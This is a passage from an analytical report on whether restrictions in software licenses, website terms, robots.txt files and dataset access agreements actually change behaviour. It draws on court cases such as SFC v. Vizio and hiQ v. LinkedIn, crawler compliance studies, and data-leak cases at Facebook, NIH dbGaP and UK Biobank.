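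Vizio argued that only copyright holders could enforce the license. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in 2022, reasoning that copyright law gives nobody a right to receive source code and that the duty to supply it is a contractual promise. This reasoning is in tension with *Jacobsen*. The appeals court in that case treated terms introduced by "provided that" as conditions, and the GPL introduces its source-code duty with the same words. The state judge agreed that the contract claim could go ahead, as DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024) explains. The judge left open whether the license is meant to benefit people who buy a product.

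In December 2025 the judge issued a tentative ruling for the Conservancy on a narrower ground. A menu on Vizio's televisions offered source code on request. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025) reports that the judge was inclined to find a direct contract because a Conservancy employee had accepted that offer. The ruling did not become final. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026) reports that the judge sent the case to trial in February 2026 because the evidence conflicted on who had made the request and when, and on whether the license was intended to give buyers a claim. She set the trial for August 2026, and the Conservancy expected a decision three to six months after it ended.

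Vizio won one point outright later in December 2025, when Orange County Superior Court held that version 2 of the GPL does not require a manufacturer to let buyers reinstall modified software while keeping the television working. The Conservancy says it never claimed that the set must keep working, but the judge read one of its written answers as including that demand. Under the ruling, a manufacturer can publish all the code and still lock the device against changes. Version 3 requires manufacturers to provide installation information for many consumer products, but much of the software in Vizio's sets, including Linux, is under version 2.

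A victory for buyers would raise p, because any customer could sue over a breach even if the programmers lacked the money or interest to do so. It might do less to raise L. Baker Botts points out that the Conservancy may struggle to prove a financial loss, though the court could order Vizio to hand over the code.

### Licenses that bar competing services

The GPL's duty to share source code does not apply to a company that runs a program on its own servers and charges customers for access, because the company never gives anyone a copy. Cloud companies built large businesses this way, using databases and other tools that smaller firms had developed. Several of those firms responded by adopting licenses much closer to true use restrictions. Their code remained public, but cloud companies could no longer freely sell it as a service.

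| Software and owner | Change announced | Main restriction | Prominent replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB, a database | October 2018 | Anyone offering it as a service must publish the source code of the whole service | Amazon DocumentDB, January 2019 |
| Elasticsearch, a search engine (Elastic) | January 2021 | No managed service, or else the MongoDB terms | OpenSearch, 2021 |
| Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud systems (HashiCorp) | August 2023 | No use in products that compete with HashiCorp's | OpenTofu, September 2023 |
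| Redis, a fast data store | March 2024 | No competing managed service, or else the MongoDB terms | Valkey, March 2024 |

MongoDB's license permits a competing service, but requires the provider to publish the source code for the database and for the software that manages, monitors, backs up and hosts the service. The large cloud companies treated this requirement as a ban.

Three of the four replacements are forks, which are separate versions that other developers build from a copy of the original code. The owners could not prevent this because they could change the license only for future versions. Amazon built OpenSearch from the last freely licensed version of Elasticsearch. Valkey appeared eight days after the Redis announcement, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle, and Amazon later priced its Valkey service below its Redis service. MongoDB's older code was under the AGPL, so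 Amazon instead wrote a separate database that accepts many of the same commands.

The move away from Terraform was also fast. According to Jewitt and colleagues, the change drove more than 140 companies to OpenTofu within six weeks. That probably overstates how many had switched by then, because the figure matches the number of companies that had publicly pledged to support the fork, and pledging takes much less work than moving systems. The organizers included start-ups whose products depended on Terraform and competed with HashiCorp's. These start-ups had to find other code, reach an agreement with HashiCorp or leave the business.

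As far as outsiders can tell, the large companies obeyed the new terms almost perfectly. In 2024 HashiCorp accused OpenTofu of copying code released under the new license, but OpenTofu's developers denied it and published their own account of where the code came from. The large companies' compliance is roughly what the deterrence model predicts for companies of their size. Mitchell's *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, a lawyer's blog post about licenses with use rules, observes that a credible legal threat can deter surprisingly well, at least among people who can be found and held to account and who read the terms.

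But the competing services did not close. Amazon kept selling search, caching and a MongoDB-like database, using code that the restrictions did not cover. The restrictions had a large effect on the use of the owners' new code, but a much smaller one on the competing services that had prompted them.

A licensor that wants money or a distinct product can still gain something when a restriction leads others to switch to a replacement, but one that objects to the activity itself gains very little. When Elastic added the AGPL as an option in 2024, its founder Shay Banon argued that the earlier license change had worked, since Amazon was now fully invested in its own fork and customers were less confused about which product was whose. Redis made the same move in 2025, and its chief executive said the restriction had achieved its goal by getting Amazon and Google to maintain their own version, though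 it had hurt relations with Redis's community. Both men had reason to present a reversal as a success, but their rivals did have to start paying for development they had previously received free. Some cloud companies also bought permission, as Alibaba did in 2019 when it agreed with MongoDB to offer the database as a service.

Smaller users are much harder to observe. A small company that quietly sells access to a restricted database ships no product that a rival could buy and take apart, so a scan like OSSPolice would miss it. Almost all the evidence on these licenses comes from firms that announced what they were doing, which one would expect to comply.

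### Caution over the JSON license

Some organizations avoided restricted code even though they didn't want to do what the license forbade. Fedora, a volunteer-built version of Linux, classed MongoDB's new license as non-free and dropped the database, although it had no plans to sell a cloud service. Such projects generally follow definitions of free or open-source software that don't allow limits on what people may use a program for, because they want to share code with everyone without checking what each recipient does with it.

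Crockford's "Good, not Evil" clause breaks the same rule, and others acted on it before Apache did. In 2009 Google's hosting service for open-source projects rejected a version of one of his tools because of the license, and its maintainer moved it to GitHub. A few years later Debian and Fedora stopped distributing the standard JSON component of the programming language PHP, which contained code under the license, and supplied a substitute. The PHP project adopted a new component in 2015. All of this took programmers' time, and the new code did much the same job as the old without the ban on evil uses.

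The clause's vagueness probably made these organizations more nervous. A company's lawyers can work out whether it sells a managed search service, but they can't guarantee that none of its customers will ever do anything evil. Apache had told its projects to replace the Java tool. In 2022 the tool's maintainers put it in the public domain, so anyone may use it for any purpose.

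## Website terms that forbid scraping

Scraping is the automated copying of web pages by a program called a crawler, or bot, perhaps for a search engine, a price-comparison service or an AI model's training data. Many website owners forbid it in their terms of service. People who open an account usually click to accept the terms, but a crawler can copy public pages without this step, and its operator may never have seen the terms. The owner then has to show that a contract existed before arguing that the operator broke it.

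Site owners can also use robots.txt, a text file at a standard address on the site, to list the pages that particular crawlers, or all crawlers, should not visit. The convention dates from 1994, and compliance is voluntary. The file is not in itself a contract, and a crawler that ignores it still receives the page. But crawlers can read robots.txt automatically, whereas a person has to read and interpret legal terms.

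### How restrictions spread

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited about 14,000 web domains whose pages had gone into three public collections of AI training text. It used archived copies of each site's robots.txt and terms from 2016 to April 2024, and weighted the results by how much text each site supplied. The share of text from sites that barred at least one major AI or archive crawler from all their pages rose from about 1 percent in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 percent in April 2024. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent. The increase began just after OpenAI and Google published names that site owners could list in robots.txt to refuse AI training.

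Restrictions in written terms were much more common, covering roughly half of the text in the three collections. A site's terms and its robots.txt file often differed. Among the largest sources in one collection, Longpre and colleagues report that 35.1 percent had terms against crawling but no robots.txt file, and 20.3 percent had a restrictive robots.txt but no terms. These figures are hard to reconcile with their finding that nearly all such sites had both documents by 2024, so some of the "missing" documents may have existed but lacked a relevant rule. They also say that most crawlers ignore written terms, but they did not measure this.

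Most sites still don't single out AI companies. *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), by Zyte, which sells scraping tools, found that 12.7 percent of top landing pages specifically banned AI crawlers and another 27.2 percent banned all bots. Only 1.8 percent explicitly allowed AI crawlers.

### Which crawlers obey robots.txt

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, built two small websites. The robots.txt file on one barred all crawlers, and the file on the other barred AI crawlers by name. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted over six months, and seven complied with the file. ByteDance's Bytespider read the file but downloaded the pages anyway, and OpenAI's ChatGPT-User visited once without reading it.

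The researchers also asked AI assistants to open the pages. The crawlers built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant obeyed the ban. Outside companies that offered add-on apps for ChatGPT ran another 23 crawlers, of which 20 never requested robots.txt and only one read and obeyed it. The well-known companies thus complied much more than the obscure ones, which have less reputation to lose.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested how crawlers respond to rule changes by putting four versions of robots.txt on a busy university website for two weeks each. The first, the baseline, allowed almost everything. The second set a 30-second wait between pages, the third limited most crawlers to one directory, and the fourth closed the site to most of them.

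| Crawler and operator | Promised to obey | Waited 30 seconds | Kept to one directory | Stayed out when site closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot, OpenAI (training data) | Yes | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot, Anthropic (training data) | Yes | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Bytespider, ByteDance (training data) | No | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| ChatGPT-User, OpenAI (pages for a chat user) | Yes | 91% | 13% | 100% |
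| PerplexityBot, Perplexity (AI search) | No | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot, Apple (AI search) | Yes | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Headless Chrome, various (automated browser) | Unknown | 4% | 28% | 1% |

Crawlers that collect data for search-engine marketing complied most with the three rules, at 70 percent on average, and automated browsers complied least, at 15 percent. These percentages are the shares of each crawler's requests, or of the time intervals between requests, that met the rule.

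Kim and colleagues conclude that crawlers are less likely to obey stricter rules. But many crawlers already met the more lenient waiting rule before it was imposed, which may partly explain the difference. PerplexityBot, for example, waited long enough 93 percent of the time, with no detectable change from the baseline. GPTBot and ClaudeBot changed their behavior when the site was closed to crawlers, which is good evidence that robots.txt affected them.

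Applebot's result is probably misleading. Apple says that when a file names Google's crawler but not Applebot, Applebot follows the rules for Google's crawler, and the university's file let Google in. Applebot obeyed in Liu and colleagues' test, where no such exception applied. Some of the other apparent breaches may have come from impostors, since any program can call itself GPTBot. The experiment covered only one site, with no comparison site to show whether traffic would have changed anyway.

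A crawler can't follow a new rule in robots.txt until it reads the file. On other sites in the study, fewer than 40 percent of AI assistants and AI search crawlers consistently checked the file at least once a week.

More recent figures come mainly from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI companies for access and therefore benefits from reports of bad behavior. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* reported that 13.26 percent of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday, a trade publication, reported that the share was 30 percent by the fourth quarter.

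In December 2025, OpenAI removed its promise that ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for chat users, would obey robots.txt, reasoning that a person had asked for the page. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 ChatGPT-User reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in robots.txt. Perplexity and Google take a similar position on such requests, while Anthropic says that all its crawlers obey robots.txt. The methods differ too much for a precise comparison with the earlier tests, but ChatGPT-User's good record in those tests seems to have depended on a policy that OpenAI could drop at will.

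### Written terms in court

Lawsuits provide the best evidence on the written terms themselves. The longest-running one involved hiQ Labs, which used public LinkedIn profiles to predict which workers might leave their employers. LinkedIn told hiQ to stop in 2017 and tried to block it, but hiQ sued and won an order requiring LinkedIn to let it continue. An appeals court upheld the order in 2019 and again in 2022, largely because copying public pages probably did not count as unauthorized access under the main US anti-hacking law.

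On the contract claim, however, the trial court held that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement through its scraping and fake accounts (Neuburger 2022, *Court Finds hiQ Breached LinkedIn's Terms Prohibiting Scraping*). The judge left some of hiQ's defenses for trial, but the parties settled a month later. Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022) reports a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and notes that the points the parties agreed on set no precedent. The settlement also barred hiQ from scraping LinkedIn and required it to delete the data, according to The Akron Legal News.

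By then hiQ was doing little scraping. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the court had already lifted the order protecting hiQ because the company had effectively ceased operating. The long dispute may have helped ruin the business, but LinkedIn's terms and warning had not persuaded hiQ to stop scraping.

Meta had less success against Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraping tools and scraped data. Bright Data had accepted Meta's terms because it had held Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Judge Edward Chen ruled against Meta in January 2024. Farella Braun + Martel's *Major Decision Affects Law of Scraping and Online Data Collection* explains that the terms governed "your use" of Meta's products, and that Chen held that copying public pages while logged out was not "use". Meta had not produced adequate evidence that Bright Data scraped while logged in.

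The law firm Quinn Emanuel cautions that the ruling depends on the wording of Meta's terms, so another site's terms could cover more. That site would still have to prove that a logged-out visitor had agreed to them. Walker's *Bright Data v Meta 2026*, a commentary for people who run scrapers, reports that after the ruling Meta dropped its remaining claim and gave up its right to appeal. Bright Data declared victory and kept selling public data.

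### When copyright law displaces the contract

A website can prove a breach of contract and still lose because of copyright preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides some claims under state law. Contract claims are state-law claims. Section 301 of the Copyright Act sets a two-part test:

1. The material must be of a kind that copyright covers, such as writing or pictures.
2. The state-law right must be equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy.

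A contract claim survives copyright preemption if it depends on an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. Courts disagree about whether a promise is enough. In *ProCD*, Judge Easterbrook thought it generally was, because a contract binds only its parties. The federal appeals court in New York took a narrower view in 2022, when the lyrics website Genius, which did not own the copyright in the lyrics, sued Google. Genius had detected copying by hiding a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes in its lyrics, and its terms forbade commercial reproduction. The court held that this promise amounted to a ban on copying and rejected the claim.

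In May 2024 Judge William Alsup dismissed a suit against Bright Data by X Corp., which owns the social network formerly called Twitter. X's claims about access failed because it had not adequately alleged harm to its servers. Its claims about copying and selling posts failed because enforcing them would conflict with the purposes of copyright law, a ground related to but separate from the section 301 test. Users owned their posts, and X had only a non-exclusive license to them. If X could forbid everyone else to copy the posts, it would in effect run a private copyright system over other people's work and restrict facts and uses that copyright law leaves free. Alsup later let X revive claims about the burden on its servers. Bright Data continued to offer data from X.

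Reddit has so far avoided this result in its suit against Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Reddit alleges that Anthropic scraped its forums for training data and that Anthropic's bots visited the site more than 100,000 times after the company said it had blocked them. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright. Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to California state court in March 2026. According to *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026), she accepted that Reddit's content was probably of a kind copyright covers, but found that the claims also concerned other matters, including how and why the bots entered the site, the load on its servers and Reddit's privacy promises to its users.

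Thompson wrote that Anthropic was bound by Reddit's user agreement, but her order settled only which court hears the case. She relied on Reddit's allegations, and any doubt counted against the company that had moved the case. Anthropic can presumably raise preemption again as a defense. Her order and Alsup's are compatible to a degree, because he too treated harm to servers differently from copying. A website that objects to how a crawler behaves on its servers therefore has a better chance than one that objects to what happens to the text later. (The same distinction matters for AI model terms that restrict what people do with a model's output.)

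Reddit's other major suit depends much less on its terms. In October 2025 Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity, the data supplier SerpApi and other scrapers, alleging that they took Reddit posts from Google's search results. Those companies did not need to visit Reddit, so Reddit relied on a law against bypassing technical protections for copyrighted work. According to its complaint, Reddit planted a test post that only Google's search crawler could reach, and Perplexity reproduced it within hours. Reddit also alleges that Perplexity's citations of Reddit rose about fortyfold after Reddit told it to stop.

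Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt, objects that Reddit does not own its users' posts and that the scrapers copied them from Google. A judge dismissed Google's own suit against SerpApi in July 2026, though Google may refile it. Days later, a judge in Manhattan largely refused to dismiss Reddit's suit, as Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* reports. That suit was still pending in November.

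### Blocking and paid deals

Where crawlers have changed their behavior, the written terms may have contributed little. The experiments varied robots.txt but not the terms, so they cannot show that the terms had any effect. Website owners have also turned to stronger tools, such as technical blocking and paid access.

Blocking works even on crawlers that would ignore a request not to scrape. Liu and colleagues found in late 2024 that about 14 percent of the 10,000 most popular websites blocked two crawlers identifying themselves as Anthropic's. Only 2 percent of those sites also named the crawlers in robots.txt. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20 percent of the web, began blocking AI training crawlers by default for new customers in 2025. In September 2026 it changed the default for new sites to block both training crawlers and bots acting for chat users on pages with advertisements.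 A scraper can get around blocking by disguising itself as an ordinary visitor, but blocking still makes copying harder, whether or not the scraper's operator has accepted a contract.

Payment changes whether crawling a site breaches its restrictions. Liu and colleagues saw 484 sites remove their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024, many of them belonging to publishers that had announced deals with OpenAI. A crawler that had been ignoring the restrictions would have become compliant once the sites removed them, without changing its behavior.

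Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, argue on Cloudflare's behalf that blocking made content scarce and so gave publishers the leverage to sell it. They count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. But Cloudflare sells the blocking tools, and the count starts about two years before Cloudflare changed its default. Some of the AI companies were probably more worried about copyright lawsuits than about being blocked.

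*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) estimates that news publishers lost about 7 percent of their traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers through robots.txt. If blocking caused that loss, at least some AI companies must have obeyed the file, since it could hardly have reduced traffic if every crawler had ignored it.

Blocking and payment explain more of the known changes in scrapers' behavior than written terms do, though terms can still help a website negotiate by giving it grounds to sue. Reddit forbids scraping in its user agreement, restricts crawlers technically, sells access to Google and OpenAI, and sues companies that it says took its data without paying. Because it does all of this at once, an outsider would struggle to tell which measure was responsible if one of those companies stopped copying Reddit.

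## Datasets released with conditions on use

A research group that releases a dataset can decide who gets a copy, whereas a website owner who forbids scraping is trying to control pages that anyone can view. Many groups let anyone download the files under a label such as "research only" or "non-commercial". Others check each applicant's identity and require a project description and an agreement signed by the applicant's institution. Open download is easier to run and reaches more people, but the provider usually can't tell who has the data. Vetting takes time and puts some people off, but the provider learns who the users are and can refuse their next request.

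### Face datasets under a non-commercial label

*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) traced what happened to three openly released image collections. DukeMTMC was video of people on Duke University's campus, meant for testing software that tracks people across cameras. Its license barred commercial use. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M held about 10 million pictures of "celebrities", many of whom were fairly ordinary people. Its license allowed only non-commercial research and forbade redistribution. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a set of news photographs, had no license. In 2019 its website added a disclaimer that it should not be used to conclude that a program was suitable for commercial purposes.

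The researchers collected papers that cited these datasets or their derivatives (such as edited copies, relabeled versions and models trained on the images) and read 946 of the papers to see which had used the data. They also found 21 GitHub repositories that offered face-recognition models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Only three kept the non-commercial restriction, and the other 18 had licenses that allow commercial use.

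Those 18 repositories are not proof that anyone sold a product. People who publish a model under a permissive license may have no commercial plans, and it was unclear whether the dataset's license covered models trained on it. But anyone who later downloaded the model would see no restriction. Peng and colleagues also found 14 online posts asking whether companies could use models trained on non-commercial data. One reply said that more or less everyone assumed the data licenses did not apply to the models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". Representatives of PyTorch and Keras, two toolkits that include models trained on the non-commercial photo collection ImageNet, suggested that commercial use of those models was generally fine but would not give an official answer. The researchers call this evidence tentative and anecdotal, and they found no clear sign of commercial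 use of DukeMTMC.

The restriction on LFW, a disclaimer, came after companies had begun using the dataset commercially. Only 3 of the 38 test results posted on its website before 2014 came from commercial systems, compared with 41 of the 49 posted after 2016. The share rose because face recognition had become good enough to sell. Most of those companies broke no rule, because the disclaimer did not yet exist. A provider who writes terms at release has to guess how people will want to use the data 10 years later.

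The creators of DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M withdrew them in April 2019, after critics pointed out that companies tied to mass surveillance had used both datasets in research. Many researchers kept using them. In a 20 percent sample of papers, Peng and colleagues counted 73 uses of DukeMTMC and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M in 2020, which implies several hundred in all. Nearly all the DukeMTMC uses, and 43 of the 54 MS-Celeb-1M uses, involved derivative datasets whose publishers had left them online. Some of these papers were probably under way before the withdrawal, so the figures overstate how many people knowingly ignored it.

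The withdrawals were also unclear. Neither dataset's creators told users to stop using it, and Microsoft's only explanation was that "the research challenge is over". The official copies of the licenses disappeared when both websites went down, so anyone who later found MS-Celeb-1M on a file-sharing site would have had trouble learning that its license forbade redistribution. Still, withdrawal did hinder some users. One student wrote on Reddit that their thesis was stuck because DukeMTMC was no longer available, and asked whether anybody had a copy.

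### Missing and wrong labels

A license label can influence only people who see it. The Data Provenance Initiative, the research group behind the audit of crawling restrictions described earlier, checked the labels on 1,858 text datasets used to fine-tune language models, meaning to train an existing model further. The group looked for the license each dataset's creators had chosen and compared it with the labels on three websites where developers find data (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023). It judged that 432 datasets were for non-commercial or academic use only.

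| Website | Showed a restriction | Showed a license allowing commercial use | Showed no license |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 0 | 58 | 374 |
| Hugging Face | 93 | 122 | 217 |
| Papers with Code | 169 | 7 | 256 |

On Hugging Face, restricted datasets were more often labeled as permitting commercial use than as forbidding it. Contributors had often mistaken the license on a project's code for the license on its data. On all three websites, the most common problem was a missing label.

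The count of 432 includes, debatably, datasets of text generated with OpenAI's models, because OpenAI's terms of use forbid using the output to develop competing models. Mahari and colleagues treated those terms as a non-commercial license but acknowledged that they may not bind someone who downloads text that another person generated. OpenAI's terms were the second most common "license" in the audit, so excluding these datasets would make the total noticeably smaller.

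The audit examined labels but did not measure what developers did. A careful developer could have found the right terms in the original paper. Mahari and colleagues point out that cautious developers avoid datasets with no stated license, including some they would be free to use. A missing label therefore limits only careful users. Accurate labels were also becoming more important, because 61 percent of the datasets released in 2023 were for non-commercial or academic use, up from an average of 20 percent in earlier years.

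### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

In the early 2010s, Facebook's controls on app developers' access to user data were stricter than open download but looser than vetting. Facebook knew who the developers were and required them to accept its platform terms, but it checked very little before giving them data. When a user installed an app, the developer could often also collect information about that user's friends. The terms prohibited developers from selling the data or passing it to data brokers and advertising services.

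In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, used a personality quiz app to collect Facebook users' data through his own company. About 300,000 people installed the app, and Facebook later estimated that he might have obtained data on up to 87 million people. Under a contract signed that June, Kogan supplied data and personality scores to SCL Elections, the British affiliate of the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. The app's terms said that his company could sell users' data, which contradicted Facebook's rules. Facebook's chief technology officer later told a UK parliamentary committee that Facebook had not read the app's terms.

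Facebook reviewed the app once, in May 2014, when Kogan asked for wider access under new, stricter rules. Facebook refused within a day because the app did not need the data. But existing apps had a year to adapt, so his continued to collect friends' data under the old rules.

Facebook learned of the transfer in December 2015, when The Guardian reported that Ted Cruz's presidential campaign was using the data. Facebook removed the app and told Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to delete the data and certify that they had done so. Kogan certified deletion in June 2016. Cambridge Analytica said in early 2016 that it had deleted the data, but did not sign a formal certificate until April 2017. Facebook did not inspect Cambridge Analytica's computers in the meantime.

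In March 2018, more than two years after learning of the breach, Facebook suspended Cambridge Analytica, its affiliate and Kogan from the platform. The suspension could do little because the data had long been outside Facebook's control. The next day The New York Times reported that copies still existed and that its journalists had seen some of the raw data. Cambridge Analytica maintained that it had deleted everything.

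Facebook paid most of the financial penalties. The UK's data protection regulator fined it £500,000, the most the law then allowed, and Facebook paid without admitting liability. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to the US Federal Trade Commission for breaking an earlier privacy order, in a case that also covered other practices. It paid another $100 million to settle charges that it had told investors that misuse of data was only a possibility when it knew of an actual case. Users later won a $725 million settlement. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, accepted orders to destroy any remaining data but paid no fine to the commission. Cambridge Analytica had collapsed in 2018 after the publicity.

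Facebook's platform terms gave it grounds to demand deletion, but they did not stop the transfer. The deletion certificates recorded only what the recipients were willing to sign, so a provider that accepts such a certificate without an inspection is still relying on the recipient's promise.

### Genomic data from the National Institutes of Health

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) checks applicants much more closely. Its database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, dbGaP, holds genetic and health data from research participants, some of whom consented only to certain kinds of study. According to NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*, each dataset's committee compares a proposed project with those limits and can approve the request, reject it or send it back for changes. The researchers and their institution also accept an agreement to use the data only for the approved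 project, and NIH grants access for only one year at a time.

NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* reports 38 violations among 42,292 approved requests up to July 2018, a rate of about 0.1 percent. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) describes each case, and 21 of the 38 were mainly mistakes by NIH, its committees or the researchers who had submitted the data, rather than misuse by recipients. In one case, NIH swapped the labels on two datasets, so the one meant for non-profit research appeared to be open to everyone.

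The other 17 cases were things that approved users or their trainees did:

| Conduct | Cases | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Research outside the approved request | 7 | Suspension for three months (5 cases) or six months (2 cases) |
| Sharing or handling data in a forbidden way | 5 | Suspension for one to six months (4 cases); no suspension (1 case) |
| Publishing or presenting results too early | 4 | Suspension for six months (3 cases); withdrawal of a conference abstract (1 case) |
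| Downloading data at a new institution without a new request | 1 | Deletion of the data and a warning |

These 17 cases amount to about one for every 2,500 approved requests. The rate per project would be higher, because a project that needs several datasets requires several requests. None of the case descriptions includes anybody selling data or trying to identify a participant. In the worst leak, a user put restricted data on a sharing site and three unapproved people downloaded it. The user reported the mistake within 24 hours of noticing it, and NIH confirmed that all three had destroyed their copies.

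Even a suspension of a few months could delay a grant or a doctoral thesis. In the deterrence model, NIH relies on V, the value of the access that a user would lose, and hardly at all on L, the legal loss. That should deter academics who want to keep using the database but do little to deter someone who needs only one download.

NIH depends heavily on users to tell it about breaches. The agreement requires them to report a violation within 24 hours of identifying it. Four of the 17 case summaries indicate how NIH found out, and in all four the user or a trainee had contacted NIH. Anyone who reads the journal can see an early publication, but an extra analysis that a researcher neither reported nor published would probably not appear in the record.

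The public count stops in 2018, but NIH has since tightened its rules. According to Dartmouth College's *dbGaP Data Management Process and Compliance Requirements*, since January 2025 users have had to keep the data on institutional or other systems that meet a federal cybersecurity standard. NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) collects responses to a further draft policy on controlled-access data, which NIH opened for comment from December 2025 to March 2026.

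### UK Biobank

UK Biobank, a charity, holds health, lifestyle and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers. In April 2026 it discovered that people were offering some of the data for sale. The report on its Oversight Committee's investigation (UK Biobank, 2026) also describes how the charity vets researchers. Staff check applicants' backgrounds, their institutions' research records and international sanctions lists, and they assess whether the project is health research in the public interest. The institution then signs a non-negotiable material transfer agreement, normally for three years. The agreement limits use of the data to the approved project, forbids selling or sharing it, and requires the institution to delete it at the end. Each institution must certify compliance every year. Staff also compare publications with the approved project and check whether the authors were registered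 on it.

For the first 12 years that UK Biobank shared its data, researchers could download most of it to their own computers. In mid-2024 UK Biobank began requiring nearly all of them to work on its online platform, which blocked direct downloads of participants' records. Researchers could still export their results, and no system checked whether those files contained records. The charity relied on training and the contract to keep researchers from exporting them.

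On April 14, 2026, an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was advertising its data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that appeared relevant. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three seemed to offer individual participants' records, without names or addresses. Alibaba removed them. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data, although a contractor acting for it obtained part of one dataset.

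UK Biobank's analysts could match records in the sellers' screenshots and samples to the data supplied to particular projects. Within three days of the warning, they had written to three Chinese institutions. The Second Xiangya Hospital replied that a postgraduate researcher had used a registered colleague's login, and Tongji Hospital gave a similar account of a temporary employee. The remaining listing was harder to explain because its screenshot matched a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset the hospital obtained from the seller had been supplied to a different project, led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. A second tip, about a data-training company, led investigators to a fifth project, at Soochow University.

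DW quotes UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, calling the leak "a clear breach of the contract they signed". But according to the hospitals, two of the sellers had signed nothing and had never been vetted. The contract bound their institutions, which had failed to control who used an account. The hospitals' explanations may be self-serving, because a hospital would rather blame a junior outsider than an approved scientist, and the Oversight Committee says it had little opportunity to verify them.

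UK Biobank banned the two hospitals that had identified a seller, as well as Beijing Chao-Yang and its partner, the China-Japan Union Hospital. It told the Second Xiangya Hospital to delete its data and began closing Tongji's projects. The UK data protection regulator opened an inquiry into whether a third party had committed a crime. UK Biobank also suspended the platform for everyone and notified 28,582 researchers, some of whom complained of missed thesis deadlines and interrupted work. The platform was still closed in early June. UK Biobank planned to reopen it only once staff or software could check every file researchers took out, and estimated that manual checks would require more than 80 full-time staff.

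By mid-2024 UK Biobank had supplied downloads to more than 4,000 projects. Counting all five projects in the investigation gives a rate of roughly one in 800, about the same as NIH's overall rate of violations. But that rate covers only data that turned up with a seller or a training company. Journals often ask researchers to publish their code, and some researchers have accidentally uploaded participants' records with it. According to The Next Web, an investigation in March 2026 found that UK Biobank data had leaked this way dozens of times through GitHub.

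The record on deletion looks much worse. Before the 2024 change, UK Biobank had allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data, and about 700 institutions whose agreements had expired had not confirmed deletion. Many of them may have deleted the data without confirming it. Even so, the duty to delete resembles the promise that Facebook obtained from Cambridge Analytica, and UK Biobank had not obtained even that assurance from these institutions.

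### Prevention or traceability

Vetting and signed agreements make misuse easier to trace. UK Biobank used screenshots and samples to identify the projects behind several leaks, and NIH could ask named people to destroy particular files and confirm that they had done so. The creators of DukeMTMC had no comparable way to find everyone with a copy. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, in *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, had to search the literature, and found at least 135 papers published after the withdrawal that used the data.

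However, tracing led UK Biobank to institutions, and only sometimes through them to a person. It also happened after the data had left the platform, and nobody can be sure that a seller has destroyed every copy. Neither the charity's monitoring service nor its own checks flagged the listings. An independent expert advising the Oversight Committee thought the charity might never have known about them without the anonymous tip.

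It is harder to tell how much misuse these systems prevent, though they probably reduce casual breaches. An approved NIH user has had to read the limits closely enough to write a proposal that fits them, while someone who finds a copied dataset on GitHub may see no terms at all. The NIH user can also lose access. One researcher reported their own unapproved study to NIH and received a three-month suspension, which suggests that at least some users take the agreement seriously. Someone who wants to sell the data has much less reason to follow the agreement, particularly if a colleague's login is enough to get the data.

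Technical limits are a better defense against that kind of person, but they can also fail. UK Biobank's platform stopped researchers from downloading the original files, so the sellers are thought to have altered the data and exported it as results, the one route protected only by a rule. *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026) argues that vetting institutions and researchers is not enough, and that even the new export limits do not address the underlying problem of relying on trust.

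The number of known incidents doesn't show how many breaches vetting prevents, mainly because that number depends on how many breaches the provider discovers. If NIH learned of every breach by an approved user, the 17 known cases would mean a true rate of 0.04 percent of requests. If it learned of one in 10, there would have been 170 breaches, or 0.4 percent of requests. If it learned of one in 100, the rate would be 4 percent. The published record is consistent with all three rates.

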